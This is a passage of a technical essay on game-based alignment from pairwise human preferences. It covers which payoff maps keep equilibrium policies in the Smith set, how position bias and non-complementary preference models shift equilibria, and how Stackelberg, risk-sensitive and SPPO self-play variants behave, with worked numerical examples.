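- The game has no penalty for drifting from the reference policy. With a penalty, the policy keeps at least a small probability on every response that the reference policy can give, so Smith consistency can hold only in the limit as the penalty shrinks. Shi and colleagues leave the game with a penalty as an open problem.

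### What each property requires

Shi and colleagues find the exact requirement on Ψ for each of three properties.

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) when t > 1/2 |
| Condorcet consistency, plus a mixed policy whenever there is no Condorcet winner | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |
| Smith consistency | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) when t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t |

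If a learned model ties each response with itself, then Ψ(1/2) = 1/2. The equation in the last row therefore implies that the model's two outputs for every pair sum to one, which is complementarity.

Strictly, the equation compares each pair's sum with twice the payoff of a response against itself, not with 1. Adding 0.05 to the payoff of whichever response comes first is therefore harmless if M(y, y) also rises to 0.55, because every payoff then rises by the same amount.

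Each requirement on Ψ is sufficient for the corresponding property to hold for every population. It is also necessary, but only in the sense that if Ψ fails it, the equilibrium policy lacks the property for at least one population. The policy may still be fine for most prompts.

### Why a Condorcet winner survives distortion

If Ψ meets the first requirement, the argument for exact preferences still works with Ψ(1/2) in place of 1/2. Always giving the Condorcet winner, y1, guarantees at least Ψ(1/2), while any other policy earns less against an opponent who always gives y1.

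The argument uses only payoffs that involve the winner, y1. With 100 responses, a model has 9,900 outputs for ordered pairs of different responses, and only 198 of them involve y1. The other 9,702 could take any values without changing the result.

For example, suppose D beats each of A, B and C by 52 to 48, while A, B and C form a cycle. Suppose the model scores each member of the cycle 0.99 against the one it beats and 0.45 against the one it loses to. An even mixture of A, B and C would then average 0.65 against an opponent using the same mixture. But the inflated scores within the cycle don't help the mixture if the opponent always chooses D, against which A, B and C each score only 0.48.

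An example with two responses shows that the requirement is also necessary. Suppose y1 beats y2 with share t. If Ψ(1 − t) is at least Ψ(1/2), a policy that always gives y2 guarantees Ψ(1/2), and a policy that always gives y1 cannot guarantee more, so always giving y1 is not the only solution. If Ψ(t) and Ψ(1 − t) are both below Ψ(1/2), a policy that always gives y1 gets only Ψ(t) against an opponent that gives y2. Mixing in a little y2 improves this worst case, so the equilibrium policy does not always give y1.

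The requirement is weak because Ψ does not need to be increasing. A model could score a 90% majority lower than a 60% majority and still be Condorcet consistent. Shi and colleagues conclude that game-based alignment is robust to errors in the learned preferences. This holds for errors in the size of majorities, but a strong position bias can push both outputs for a pair above one half, which breaks the requirement. A model is also most likely to get the direction of a majority wrong when people are almost evenly divided.

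### How complementarity keeps other responses out

If the Smith set has several members, each loses to another member, so the opponent can't rely on a single response as it could with a Condorcet winner. It may have to mix several members, and the payoff then depends on how a mixture scores against itself. Complementarity determines that score. All three steps of the proof for exact preferences carry over to any Ψ that meets the third requirement in the table, with Ψ(1/2) in place of 1/2.

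1. **Every policy scores exactly Ψ(1/2) against itself,** because the payoffs for the two orders of a pair average Ψ(1/2).

2. **The value of the game is Ψ(1/2),** because either player can copy the other.

3. **A policy that gives responses outside the Smith set is worth less than that.** If it also gives members of the set, it earns less than Ψ(1/2) against an opponent who uses the same policy with the outside responses removed. If it gives no members, it earns less than Ψ(1/2) against any member.

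The equation Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) combines two inequalities. Step 2 of the proof needs the sum to be at least 2Ψ(1/2). If it were lower, copying the opponent might earn less than Ψ(1/2), and the value of the game could drop far enough for an outside response to match it. Step 3 needs the sum to be at most 2Ψ(1/2). If it were higher, the members could earn more than Ψ(1/2) against one another, which could make up for what the outside responses lose. There is a separate counterexample for the failure of each inequality.

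The proof also covers models whose errors differ from pair to pair. It requires only that the two outputs for each pair sum to one and that every response outside the Smith set score below one half against every member. The model can even get majorities within the Smith set backwards. Such mistakes can change the proportions of the mixture or drop some members from it, but they cannot bring in a response from outside the set.

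Recent work often builds complementarity into the definition of the game, though a learned model may not satisfy it. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), for example, arranges the preference probabilities in a matrix P and requires that P plus its transpose (P with its rows and columns swapped) be a matrix of ones.

### When the outputs sum to less than one

Shi and colleagues use a game with four responses to show what goes wrong when pair sums are too low. Three of the responses, y1, y2 and y3, form a cycle, and each beats the fourth, y4, so the Smith set is {y1, y2, y3}.

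The earlier population with A, B, C and D has these preferences if 52% of people, instead of 60%, place the fourth response, y4, last and the rest place it first. Each majority in the cycle is two to one, and y4 loses to each of the others by 52 to 48. Suppose the learned model gives the correct probabilities for the contests with y4, but gives 0.70 to the winner and 0.15 to the loser of each pair in the cycle.

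| First player's response | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Against y4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| y2 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| y3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| y4 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of every majority, since each winner scores above one half and each loser below it. But the two outputs for a pair in the cycle sum to 0.85 rather than 1.

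A policy that always gives y4 has a worst-case score of 0.48, and no other policy does as well. Against an opponent that gives y1, y2 and y3 a third of the time each, each member of the cycle averages (0.50 + 0.70 + 0.15) / 3 = 0.45, while y4 scores 0.48. Any policy that gives y1, y2 or y3 with positive probability therefore scores below 0.48 against this opponent. The only equilibrium policy is to always give y4, although a majority prefers each of the other three to y4.

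The low sums reduce the scores of the cycle's members more than they reduce y4's. Each member scores 0.20 above an even result against the response it beats and 0.35 below against the one that beats it, so it averages 0.05 below even against an equal mix of the three. Against the same mix, y4 scores only 0.02 below even, because its comparisons are accurate. It would remain the equilibrium even if it lost to the others by 54 to 46.

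The opponent's equilibrium policies, by contrast, produce only y1, y2 and y3. If the payoffs were complementary, the two players would be interchangeable and their policies would have the same properties. Here the payoffs are not complementary, and training keeps the wrong player's policy.

The same construction proves that pair sums must never be too low. Let t be the share of people on the winning side of each pair in the cycle, and let s be the share who prefer each member of the cycle to the fourth response. The fourth response takes over whenever

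Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) + Ψ(1/2) ≤ 3Ψ(1 − s)

Smith consistency therefore requires the left side to be larger than the right for every t and s above one half. As s falls towards one half, the fourth response comes closer to a tie and Ψ(1 − s) approaches Ψ(1/2) by continuity, so Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2).

However small the shortfall, a response that loses narrowly enough to every member of the cycle can take over. If the pairs in the cycle summed to 0.97 instead of 0.85, the members would average 0.49, and a response that lost to each of them by 0.505 to 0.495 would take over.

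This game also proves that the requirement for mixed policies is necessary, because it has no Condorcet winner and yet the policy collapses to a single response. The requirement is also sufficient. When no pair sum is too low, every policy scores at least Ψ(1/2) against itself, so the first player can secure at least Ψ(1/2). Without a Condorcet winner, a policy that always gives one response cannot achieve this, because some other response beats it and keeps its score below Ψ(1/2).

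### When the outputs sum to more than one

The other counterexample has six responses in two cycles of three. Every response in the better cycle beats every response in the worse one, so the better cycle is the Smith set. In one such population, 52% of people rank all three better responses above all three worse ones, and the other 48% do the reverse. Within each cycle, the three rotated rankings are equally common.

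Suppose the model is again accurate on the close comparisons, with 0.52 for a better response against a worse one and 0.48 in the other order. Within each cycle, it gives 0.85 for the winner of a pair against the loser and 0.40 in the other order. Every output is on the correct side of 0.5, but the two outputs for a pair within a cycle sum to 1.25 instead of 1.

The three responses in a cycle are interchangeable, so each player gives them equal probability and chooses only how often to draw from each cycle. When both players draw from the same cycle, the first player's average payoff is (0.50 + 0.85 + 0.40) / 3 = 0.583.

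| First player draws from | Opponent draws from better cycle | Opponent draws from worse cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Better cycle | 0.583 | 0.520 |
| Worse cycle | 0.480 | 0.583 |

The first player now benefits from drawing from the same cycle as the opponent, and the opponent benefits from avoiding this. If the first player always used the better cycle, the opponent would use the worse one and hold the payoff to 0.520. To do better, the first player must mix. Let p be the probability of the better cycle. The worst case is highest when both columns give the same average:

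0.583p + 0.480(1 − p) = 0.520p + 0.583(1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.62, which gives a payoff of 0.544 whatever the opponent does. The only equilibrium policy therefore picks a response from the better cycle 62% of the time and from the worse cycle 38%, or about 13% for each worse response. Using the opponent's equilibrium policy instead would not help, because it is even further from the Smith set, with 62% on the worse cycle.

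The single outside response in the first counterexample, y4, could not benefit from high sums in this way. With the outputs of 0.85 and 0.40, an even mixture of the cycle scores 0.583 against members of the cycle and 0.52 against y4, while y4 scores only 0.48 and 0.50 respectively. Outside responses can benefit from high sums only if they form a cycle of their own, so that they too score more than one half on average against one another.

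Shi and colleagues use the six-response game to prove that pair sums must never be too high. With t and s defined as before, the worse cycle enters the equilibrium policy whenever

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) + Ψ(1/2) > 3Ψ(s)

Smith consistency rules this out for every s above one half. As s falls towards one half, the condition becomes Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≤ 2Ψ(1/2). The game of four responses gives the opposite inequality, so Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2).

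Small excesses matter too if the cycles are closely matched. If the two preference probabilities for each pair within a cycle sum to 1.03 and the better cycle wins by 50.5 to 49.5, the worse cycle still gets 25% of the probability.

Low sums made the policy collapse to one response, which a developer might notice. With high sums, the policy drew on all six responses, and a developer who valued diversity might welcome that. Variety is therefore not evidence that a policy respects majorities. High sums meet the requirement for mixed policies but not the one for Smith consistency.

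### Log-odds payoffs

The map Ψ(t) = log(t / (1 − t)) turns a preference probability into its log-odds. Swapping the two responses replaces t with 1 − t, which inverts the fraction and so flips the sign of the logarithm. Hence Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 0, and Ψ(1/2) = log 1 = 0. The map is continuous and negative below one half, so it meets the requirement for Smith consistency. Every preference probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1, because a unanimous preference would have an infinite payoff.

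Log-odds payoffs link the preference game to reward training. If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the log-odds of y over y' equal the difference in their scores, r(y) − r(y'), so the first player's payoff is the average score of its own policy minus that of the opponent's. The opponent's choice affects only the second term, so the first player should maximise its average score, as in reward training without a penalty. If preferences contain cycles, no such scores exist, but the log-odds still do. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the game with log-odds payoffs as a natural generalisation of reward training, with the advantage that its solution stays in the Smith set.

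With a learned model, the payoff can depend on how a developer computes the log-odds. The formula log(M(y, y') / (1 − M(y, y'))) uses the model's output for only one order, so a violation of complementarity carries over into the payoff. The formula log(M(y, y') / M(y', y)) uses both orders and changes sign when y and y' are swapped, whether or not the model is complementary. The two formulas give the same result for human shares.

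### Step payoffs

The requirement for Smith consistency assumes that Ψ is continuous at one half. Shi and colleagues give an example that breaks this assumption. Every majority win earns the same payoff, W, every loss earns the same payoff, L, and a response against itself earns a payoff strictly between the two. The game is Smith consistent for any such values. With W = 0.9, L = 0.3 and 0.5 for a response against itself, the payoffs for a win and the corresponding loss sum to 1.2, yet the policy still chooses only responses in the Smith set.

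Step payoffs avoid both counterexamples, which depend on a response outside the Smith set that nearly ties with its members. Under a continuous map, a response that loses by 50.1 to 49.9 earns almost as much as one that ties, but under a step map it earns the same as one that everyone rejects. In the game of six responses, with the values above, the better cycle earns 0.9 against the worse one and only 0.567 on average against itself, so neither player has a reason to use the worse cycle.

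The general proof replaces outside responses with a member of the Smith set. Suppose the opponent gives some member m with positive probability, and the first player sometimes gives outside responses. If the first player gives m in their place, the payoff cannot fall in any comparison:

- Against an outside response, m earns W, the highest payoff there is.
- Against a member, an outside response earns L, the lowest payoff there is, so m does at least as well.
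- Against m itself, the payoff rises from L to the payoff for a tie.

The replacement is strictly better, so the original policy could not have been part of an equilibrium. In the remaining case, the opponent never gives a member of the Smith set, so the first player could earn W every time by giving one. This cannot be an equilibrium either, because an opponent who spread probability evenly over the Smith set would keep the expected payoff of every policy below W.

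The exception is of limited use in practice. A model with step payoffs must pick the right side of every majority, even one of 50.1%, and treat it the same as a unanimous one. Finding which side holds so narrow a majority would take an unrealistic number of labels.

### What Smith consistency leaves open

Payoff maps that are all Smith consistent can still lead to different policies. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker give an example with five voters and three options. Two voters rank the options a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, a, b. Option a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 4 to 1, and c beats a by 3 to 2. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the payoff between the other two, so a gets the highest probability if the payoff map gives b's larger majority over c a larger payoff.

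| Payoff | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Log-odds | 63% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Step (win 1, loss 0, tie 1/2) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The differences can be much larger. Brandl and colleagues cite a known example in which step payoffs and raw margins lead to policies with no option in common. A developer also cannot fully control the proportions by changing the payoff map, since Shi and colleagues prove that no smooth map makes the equilibrium match a chosen target distribution in general.

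Voting theory gives two reasons to use raw preference probabilities as payoffs, although Shi and colleagues remark that developers have no particular reason to do so. The first is that they avoid waste, where a different lottery would be better for every voter. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker construct an example with nine options, a to i, and five voters, in which step payoffs give every option a probability of 1/9. Every voter ranks each of g, h and i directly below a different one of d, e and f, so moving the probability of g, h and i to d, e and f would give every voter a better lottery. They prove that, among the rules in Fishburn's family, only those that use raw margins always avoid such waste. Log-odds payoffs can therefore produce it too.

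The other reason concerns consistency between groups. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, consider two requirements:

- If two separate groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group should choose it as well.
- Independence of clones should cover variants that every voter ranks next to one another, and these variants should divide their share in the proportions they would receive if voters compared only them.

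Under mild technical conditions, the only rule that meets both requirements is the one that returns the equilibrium policies for raw margins. It meets the first because the margins of a combined group are weighted averages of the margins of its parts, so a policy that no alternative beats in either part is also unbeaten in the whole. Log-odds and step payoffs do not average in this way.

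## Which violations change the equilibrium, and what do they cost?

Shi and colleagues' theorem on Smith consistency covers every population, but a violation in a particular model may do no harm on a given prompt. Whether it does depends largely on how strong the responses outside the Smith set are. In the previous section's game with low sums, the fourth response took over the policy even though it lost to each member of the cycle by 52 to 48. If it had lost by 56 to 44, it would have stayed out of the policy despite the same faulty outputs.

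Most of this section uses one example with four responses. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.7 to 0.3, and D loses to all three by 0.48 to 0.52. The Smith set is {A, B, C}. With exact payoffs, the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D.

### A constant bonus for the first response

A preference model that adds the same bonus c to every output, including the output for a response against itself, fails a complementarity test on every pair, because the outputs for the two orders sum to 1 + 2c instead of 1. Its equilibrium doesn't change, because every payoff rises by the same amount.

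The bonus becomes harmful if the developer then sets M(y, y) to 1/2, as Shi and colleagues suggest. With c = 0.1, the outputs within the cycle become 0.8 and 0.4, and each member of the cycle averages (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.567 against an even mixture of A, B and C.

| First player's response | Against an even mixture of A, B and C | Against D |
|---|---|---|
| A, B or C | 0.567 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.50 |

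Let p be the total probability of A, B and C. The worst case is highest when both columns give the same average:

0.567p + 0.58(1 − p) = 0.62p + 0.50(1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.6, so the equilibrium policy gives D 40% of the time. The size of the majorities within the cycle doesn't matter, because only their sums enter the calculation.

Subtracting 0.1 from every payoff shows why this happens. All comparisons between different responses are then exact, but a response scores 0.4 against itself. Setting the diagonal (the outputs for a response against itself) to 0.5 therefore gives the first player a 0.1 penalty whenever both players give the same response. The first player spreads its answers out to avoid the penalty, and D gives it one more response to use.

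A bonus of 0.1 can displace a Condorcet winner. If y1 beats y2 by 55 to 45 and there are no other responses, the equilibrium policy gives y1 only 25% of the time. The same bonus does not displace a winner that beats every other response by more than 60 to 40, because the model's outputs for the losers against the winner stay below one half even with the bonus included.

### How often a response meets itself

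Changing the diagonal by some amount changes the payoff between two policies by that amount times the probability that both give the same response. This probability may be large for one-word answers, but two samples of several hundred words are almost never identical, so the diagonal hardly affects the payoffs there.

Suppose each of the four responses comes in k wordings that people like equally, and the model adds 0.1 to every comparison except those between identical texts. When both players choose the same response and mix its wordings evenly, their texts are identical, and so miss the added 0.1, only one time in k. The equilibrium policy excludes D if D's shortfall against the cycle, here 0.02, is larger than 0.1 / (3k). This threshold is 0.033 with one wording, so the policy includes D, but 0.017 with two, so it never gives D. Forcing the diagonal to 1/2 is therefore mainly a risk for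 short answers, or for a policy that has collapsed to a few responses.

### A bonus on the log-odds

A constant bonus on win probabilities can't apply to every pair, since adding 0.1 to a 95% chance of winning would exceed 100%. The order-effect model of Cai, Fan and colleagues adds the bonus b to the log-odds instead, so it changes the win probability most for close pairs. With b = 1, the first of two equally good responses wins 73% of the time. GPT-4o-mini showed a bias of about this size on summaries, though towards the second position. Suppose the log-odds within the cycle are +2 and −2, and D has log-odds of −0.1 against each member.

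| Comparison | True probability | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Winner against loser, within the cycle | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Loser against winner, within the cycle | 0.119 | 0.269 |
| Member of the cycle against D | 0.525 | 0.750 |
| D against a member of the cycle | 0.475 | 0.711 |
| Any response against itself | 0.500 | 0.731 |

Against an opponent who mixes A, B and C evenly, each of the three averages (0.953 + 0.269 + 0.731) / 3 = 0.651, while D scores 0.711. D scores at least 0.711 against any opponent, so the only equilibrium policy always gives D, even though people prefer each of the others to D 52.5% of the time.

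The two preference probabilities for every pair of outputs here sum to more than one, yet the failure is the kind that low sums cause. This is because Smith consistency compares each sum with twice the diagonal, which is 1.46, and the sum within the cycle is only 1.22. That sum is lower because the logistic function flattens out, so the bonus adds less to clear-cut comparisons.

The equilibrium policy switches from never giving D at b = 0.25 to always giving D at b = 0.26. With b = −1, which favours the second position, the sums within the cycle exceed twice the diagonal. A single outside response cannot benefit from high sums, so the policy never gives D. The same judge can therefore be harmless or harmful in this game, depending on whether the policy's own response goes first or second.

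Using log-odds as payoffs removes the problem, because the bonus then adds the same constant to every payoff, including those on the diagonal. Log-odds bias also never displaces a Condorcet winner if the diagonal payoffs come from the model, because any response that loses to the winner scores less against it than the winner scores against itself.

Real biases are less regular than either formula. Cai, Fan and colleagues note that order sensitivity varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. Errors that vary between pairs can cancel in a summary statistic and still change the policy. In the earlier cycle of 0.7 and 0.3, suppose the model lowers every output within the cycle by 0.03 and raises every output between D and the others by 0.03, with the diagonal at 1/2. The two outputs for a pair then sum to 0.94 for three pairs and 1.06 for the other three, which averages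 exactly 1, but the equilibrium policy chooses D 87.5% of the time.

### How much win rate an error can cost

A short argument bounds the damage that errors of any pattern can cause. Suppose every output of M, including those on the diagonal, is within ε of the true share in P. Let π* be the equilibrium policy for P and π̂ the one for M.

1. Under P, π* scores at least 1/2 against every opponent. Under M it therefore scores at least 1/2 − ε.
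2. No policy has a better worst case under M than π̂, so π̂ also scores at least 1/2 − ε under M.
3. Going back from M to P costs at most another ε.

Hence, for every opponent π',

P(π̂ ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 − 2ε

The argument does not require M to be complementary or to get any majority right. Adding a constant to every output changes nothing, so 2ε can be replaced by the gap between the largest and smallest signed errors. A constant bonus of 0.2 then contributes zero.

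The table compares this guarantee with what happens in five games, two of them from the previous section.

| Model's error | Probability outside the Smith set | True worst-case win rate | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 0.1, diagonal fixed at 1/2 | 40% | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Log-odds bonus of 1 | 100% | 47.5% | 33.6% |
| Errors of ±0.03 that average out | 87.5% | 48.3% | 44.0% |
| Low sums within a cycle | 100% | 48.0% | 28.3% |
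| High sums within two cycles | 38% | 49.2% | 31.7% |

The probability outside the Smith set jumps by 38 to 100 percentage points, while the worst-case win rate falls by less than three. The bound explains the contrast. Suppose the policy gives outside responses with total probability q, and each of them wins at most 1/2 − d of comparisons with any member of the Smith set. An opponent who keeps only the policy's Smith-set responses, in the same proportions, holds the policy to 1/2 − qd or less. Since the policy is guaranteed at least 1/2 − 2ε,

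q ≤ 2ε / d

A response outside the Smith set can take over the policy only if it nearly ties with the set's members. With errors of up to 0.03, responses that lose to every member by 90 to 10 can take up at most 15% of the policy, while responses that lose by 52 to 48 can take up all of it.

Collecting enough labels to make ε small for every pair is expensive. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) derives a bound on the largest error of a pairwise model that estimates each pair from its own n labels. For 20 responses and 100 labels per pair, the bound is 0.21 at 95% confidence, which guarantees a win rate of only 8%. Guaranteeing 45% would take about 7,150 labels per pair, or 1.4 million for a single prompt. A reward model can pool labels across pairs, which lowers the bound to 0.08 with 100 labels per pair.

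Formenti and colleagues use this comparison to argue that pairwise models can be more prone to exploitation. The comparison uses upper bounds, not actual errors, and assumes that true preferences follow a set of scores. If true preferences contain a cycle with majorities of 0.7, a reward model that predicts even splits is wrong by 0.2 on each pair, and more labels do not reduce that error. A neural pairwise model shares information between similar texts, so it should need far fewer labels than the bound suggests.

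### Support or win rate

Smith consistency constrains a policy's support (the responses it gives with positive probability) but guarantees little about its win rate. In a cycle where y1 beats y2 55% of the time, y2 beats y3 60% and y3 beats y1 70%, step payoffs, which are Smith consistent, lead to a policy that gives each response a third of the time. This policy wins only 46.7% of the time against y3, which is worse than any policy in the table above, including the two that never give a member of the Smith set.

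Larger losses are possible even when the preference model is complementary and predicts the winner of each pair correctly. If such a model estimates the three majorities as 51%, 99% and 51%, its equilibrium policy gives y1 96% of the time. The policy stays inside the Smith set but loses to y3 in 69% of comparisons.

For most purposes, win rate measures damage better than membership of the Smith set does. It shows how often people would have preferred another answer, and it changes gradually as preferences change. Smith set membership can depend on whether a majority is 50.1% or 49.9%, but a policy that puts all its weight on one side of such a near-tie does readers little harm.

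Checking a policy's support is useful because rare failures barely change an average. If 1% of a policy's answers are ones that everyone rejects, its win rate falls by at most half a percentage point, but those answers might be dangerous. The Smith set is only a crude protection against this, because it depends on how many people prefer each answer, not on how strongly they prefer it. An answer that 51% of people slightly prefer and 49% find harmful can be the Condorcet winner. A developer worried about rare harm needs a separate measure of harm, whichever of the two criteria the equilibrium meets.

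### Games in which one player moves second

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) changes the game so that the players move in turn, as in Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 market model. A Leader gives a response y, and a Follower sees it and gives a reply y'. The Leader wants to maximise P(y ≻ y') and the Follower wants to minimise it.

When both players pay a penalty for drifting from their reference policies, the game has exactly one equilibrium for any preference function, complementary or not. Without penalties, the Leader has no reason to mix, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying. The Leader simply gives the response whose worst defeat is mildest:

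the y that maximises the minimum over y' of P(y ≻ y')

Pásztor and colleagues illustrate this with three types of annotator, who rank the responses A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. If the types make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, the ordinary equilibrium policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 50%, 20% and 30%. The Leader always gives A, which does worst against C, where 40% of annotators prefer A, and the Follower replies with C.

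Pásztor and colleagues present the Leader's decisiveness as an advantage where consistency matters, but the Leader isn't Smith consistent, even when the payoffs are exact. In the running example, A, B and C each have a worst result of 0.3, while D's is 0.48, so the Leader always gives D, which is outside the Smith set. Voting theorists call this rule minimax, and a standard objection to it is that it can choose outside the Smith set. The Follower partly corrects this, because its best reply to D is a member of the cycle. When a Smith set has several responses, the Follower's best reply to any member is another member.

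The Follower also helps users who ask for another answer. Suppose the three types are equally common and a user's favourite is A. Independent samples from the ordinary equilibrium include A within two tries 56% of the time and within three tries 70% of the time. If the Follower replies to each previous answer, the chances rise to 67% and 100%, because it goes through all three answers in the cycle before repeating one.

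Pásztor and colleagues trained one Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters to play both Leader and Follower, using preferences estimated from the human ratings in HelpSteer2. The Leader beat the original model 73% of the time and tied with a policy trained by Nash learning. The Follower beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time. These win rates come from the preference model, so they do not show whether people would agree.

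With an eight-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of precise instruction-following, rose from 67.5% to 71.7% for the Leader but fell to 61.9% for the Follower.

Formenti and colleagues generalize this game by allowing any payoff u(y, y') for the Follower. Setting u to the probability that people prefer the Follower's reply recovers the earlier game. They derive the equilibrium with penalties in closed form, assuming finitely many responses and reference policies that give each one positive probability. If τ_F and τ_L are the players' penalty coefficients, the Follower multiplies its reference probability for each reply y' by exp(u(y, y') / τ_F) and divides by Z(y), the sum of these products over all replies. The Leader multiplies its own reference probability for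 y by Z(y) to the power −τ_F / τ_L and rescales, which lowers the probability of responses that leave the Follower a good reply.

Pásztor and colleagues left open whether a training algorithm's final policies, as opposed to their average over training, converge to this equilibrium. Formenti and colleagues prove that they do, at a geometric rate, for an algorithm in which the Follower learns faster than the Leader. The proof covers policies stored as tables of probabilities, not neural networks.

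Their own game is designed to find a preference model's mistakes. They train five complementary preference models on separate data and use the variance of their outputs as the payoff. The Follower looks for replies that make the variance high, and the Leader looks for responses that leave little room for it to rise. They treat the preferences of another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as correct, so the "errors" are departures from those preferences.

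Disagreement predicted error moderately well. The models' average prediction was wrong on 24.3% of held-out comparisons overall and on 40.6% of the tenth with the highest variance. After training, 9.6% of the comparisons that the two policies generated were both confirmed errors and above a fixed variance threshold, up from 4.4% before training. But the share of all generated comparisons that were errors fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. So the method makes errors easier to find by their variance, without producing more of them. Formenti and colleagues have not yet tested whether correcting these errors improves the preference models.

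The diagonal, meaning the models' outputs for pairs of identical responses, matters more in these games than in the ordinary one because the Follower can see the Leader's response and copy it. Formenti and colleagues considered a payoff that is highest when the models' average output is 1/2, but rejected it because copying always earns the maximum. Using the variance of the outputs as the payoff avoids this only because each of their models gives exactly 1/2 to identical responses, which makes the variance zero. If the models had position biases of different sizes, their outputs for identical responses would differ, and the Follower could earn a reward by copying the Leader.

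### Games that weigh bad outcomes more heavily

*Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* keeps simultaneous moves but changes how a player values a response. The ordinary game uses the average payoff against the opponent's policy, so a response that is acceptable in every comparison can score the same as one that wins easily in some and loses badly in others. The paper replaces the average with a convex risk measure, a tool from finance that gives bad outcomes more weight. One example is conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes, such as the worst third.

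The theory assumes complementarity so that training can pit one policy against itself. For any risk measure that rises by c when every outcome rises by c, complementarity makes the two players' scores differ by the same constant for every response, so both players face the same problem. The paper justifies the assumption by saying that the preference model outputs probabilities, but the probabilities for the two orders of a pair need not sum to 1. Unless they have the same sum for every pair, the argument fails and training may need to keep two policies.

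Complementarity does not make these games Smith consistent either. Suppose players in the running example judge each response by its worst third of outcomes, with no penalty for drift. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, each of the three scores 0.3 and D scores 0.48. An equilibrium policy plays D with probability 8/9 and each of the others with probability 1/27. Caution and sequential play both favour D because it never loses by much.

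With a drift penalty, the paper proves that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the preference model. If two complementary models' outputs differ by at most ε, payoffs are ordinary averages, and the penalty coefficient is τ, then the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two equilibrium policies, which measures how far apart they are, is at most (ε/τ)². With ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.1, at most about 21 percentage points of probability can move between responses. With τ = 0.001, the value Pásztor and colleagues selected, the bound is 900, which is too large to limit the change. The bound therefore rules out the sudden jumps in the earlier examples only if the penalty coefficient is large compared with the model's errors.

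The experiments used a language model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and counted a win only when a response was both preferred and safer. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of the time and its closest ordinary counterpart won 27.1%, with each figure uncertain by about 10 points. On the worst quarter, averaged over four sets of prompts, that policy gained 5.0 points, while the other four risk-sensitive variants gained between 0.2 and 2.0. These tests support the theory only indirectly, because they measure bad results across prompts, while the change to the game concerns bad results against different opposing responses to the same prompt.

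## What do self-play training algorithms converge to?

We can solve for the equilibrium policy by hand when there are only three or four responses. A language model can give far more responses than anyone could list, so training has to approach the equilibrium in steps, using samples. Most methods do this by self-play, in which the policy plays against itself or a close variant of itself. Self-play requires keeping only one model in memory. It is valid because complementarity makes the two players' positions identical. Without complementarity, the target of self-play differs from the max-min policy, and training may never converge.

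### Multiplicative weights and SPPO

Wu and colleagues base their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), on an update rule that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire analysed in 1999:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) × exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Here P(y ≻ π_t) is the probability that y beats a response drawn from the current policy π_t, η is the step size, and ∝ means that the new probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose y1 beats y2, y2 beats y3 and y3 beats y1, each with probability 0.7, and the current policy produces them with probabilities 50%, 25% and 25%. Their win rates against this policy are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.55. With η = 1, the new probabilities are about 50.0%, 23.8% and 26.3%.

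The rule's guarantee applies to the average of all the policies, not the latest one. Over T rounds, its average win rate is almost as high as the best single response would have had against the same opponents, and the gap shrinks like 1/√T. In self-play, the policy's opponent in each round is itself, so complementarity fixes its win rate at exactly 1/2. The best single response therefore averages at most 1/2 plus the gap against these policies, so no response beats the average policy with a probability above that.

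Using the average policy requires storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each prompt, so developers deploy the latest version instead. The shortfall also depends on how improbable the equilibrium's responses are under the starting model. These probabilities are tiny for long texts, and Wu and colleagues ran only three rounds, so we can infer almost nothing about their trained models from the guarantee.

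To apply the rule to a language model, SPPO samples five responses per prompt, estimates each one's win rate against the five, and trains on the best and worst. The loss for a response is

(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η(win rate − 1/2))²

A response should become more probable if it wins more than half the time and less probable if it wins less than that. The threshold of 1/2 replaces the exact rescaling term, which takes too much computation. Wu and colleagues derive it by assuming that each verdict is a coin flip. If the responses had a strict ranking instead, the right constant at their step size of 1,000 would be nearly 1.

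Subtracting 1/2 also assumes complementarity. If a preference model added 0.1 to the score of whichever response came first, and the sampled response always came first, a response that people prefer 45% of the time could score up to 55%, and training would then make it more probable. Munos and colleagues also subtract 1/2 from the payoff, but in a policy-gradient update, where subtracting any constant affects only the noise and not the expected update.

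### Why the latest policy circles

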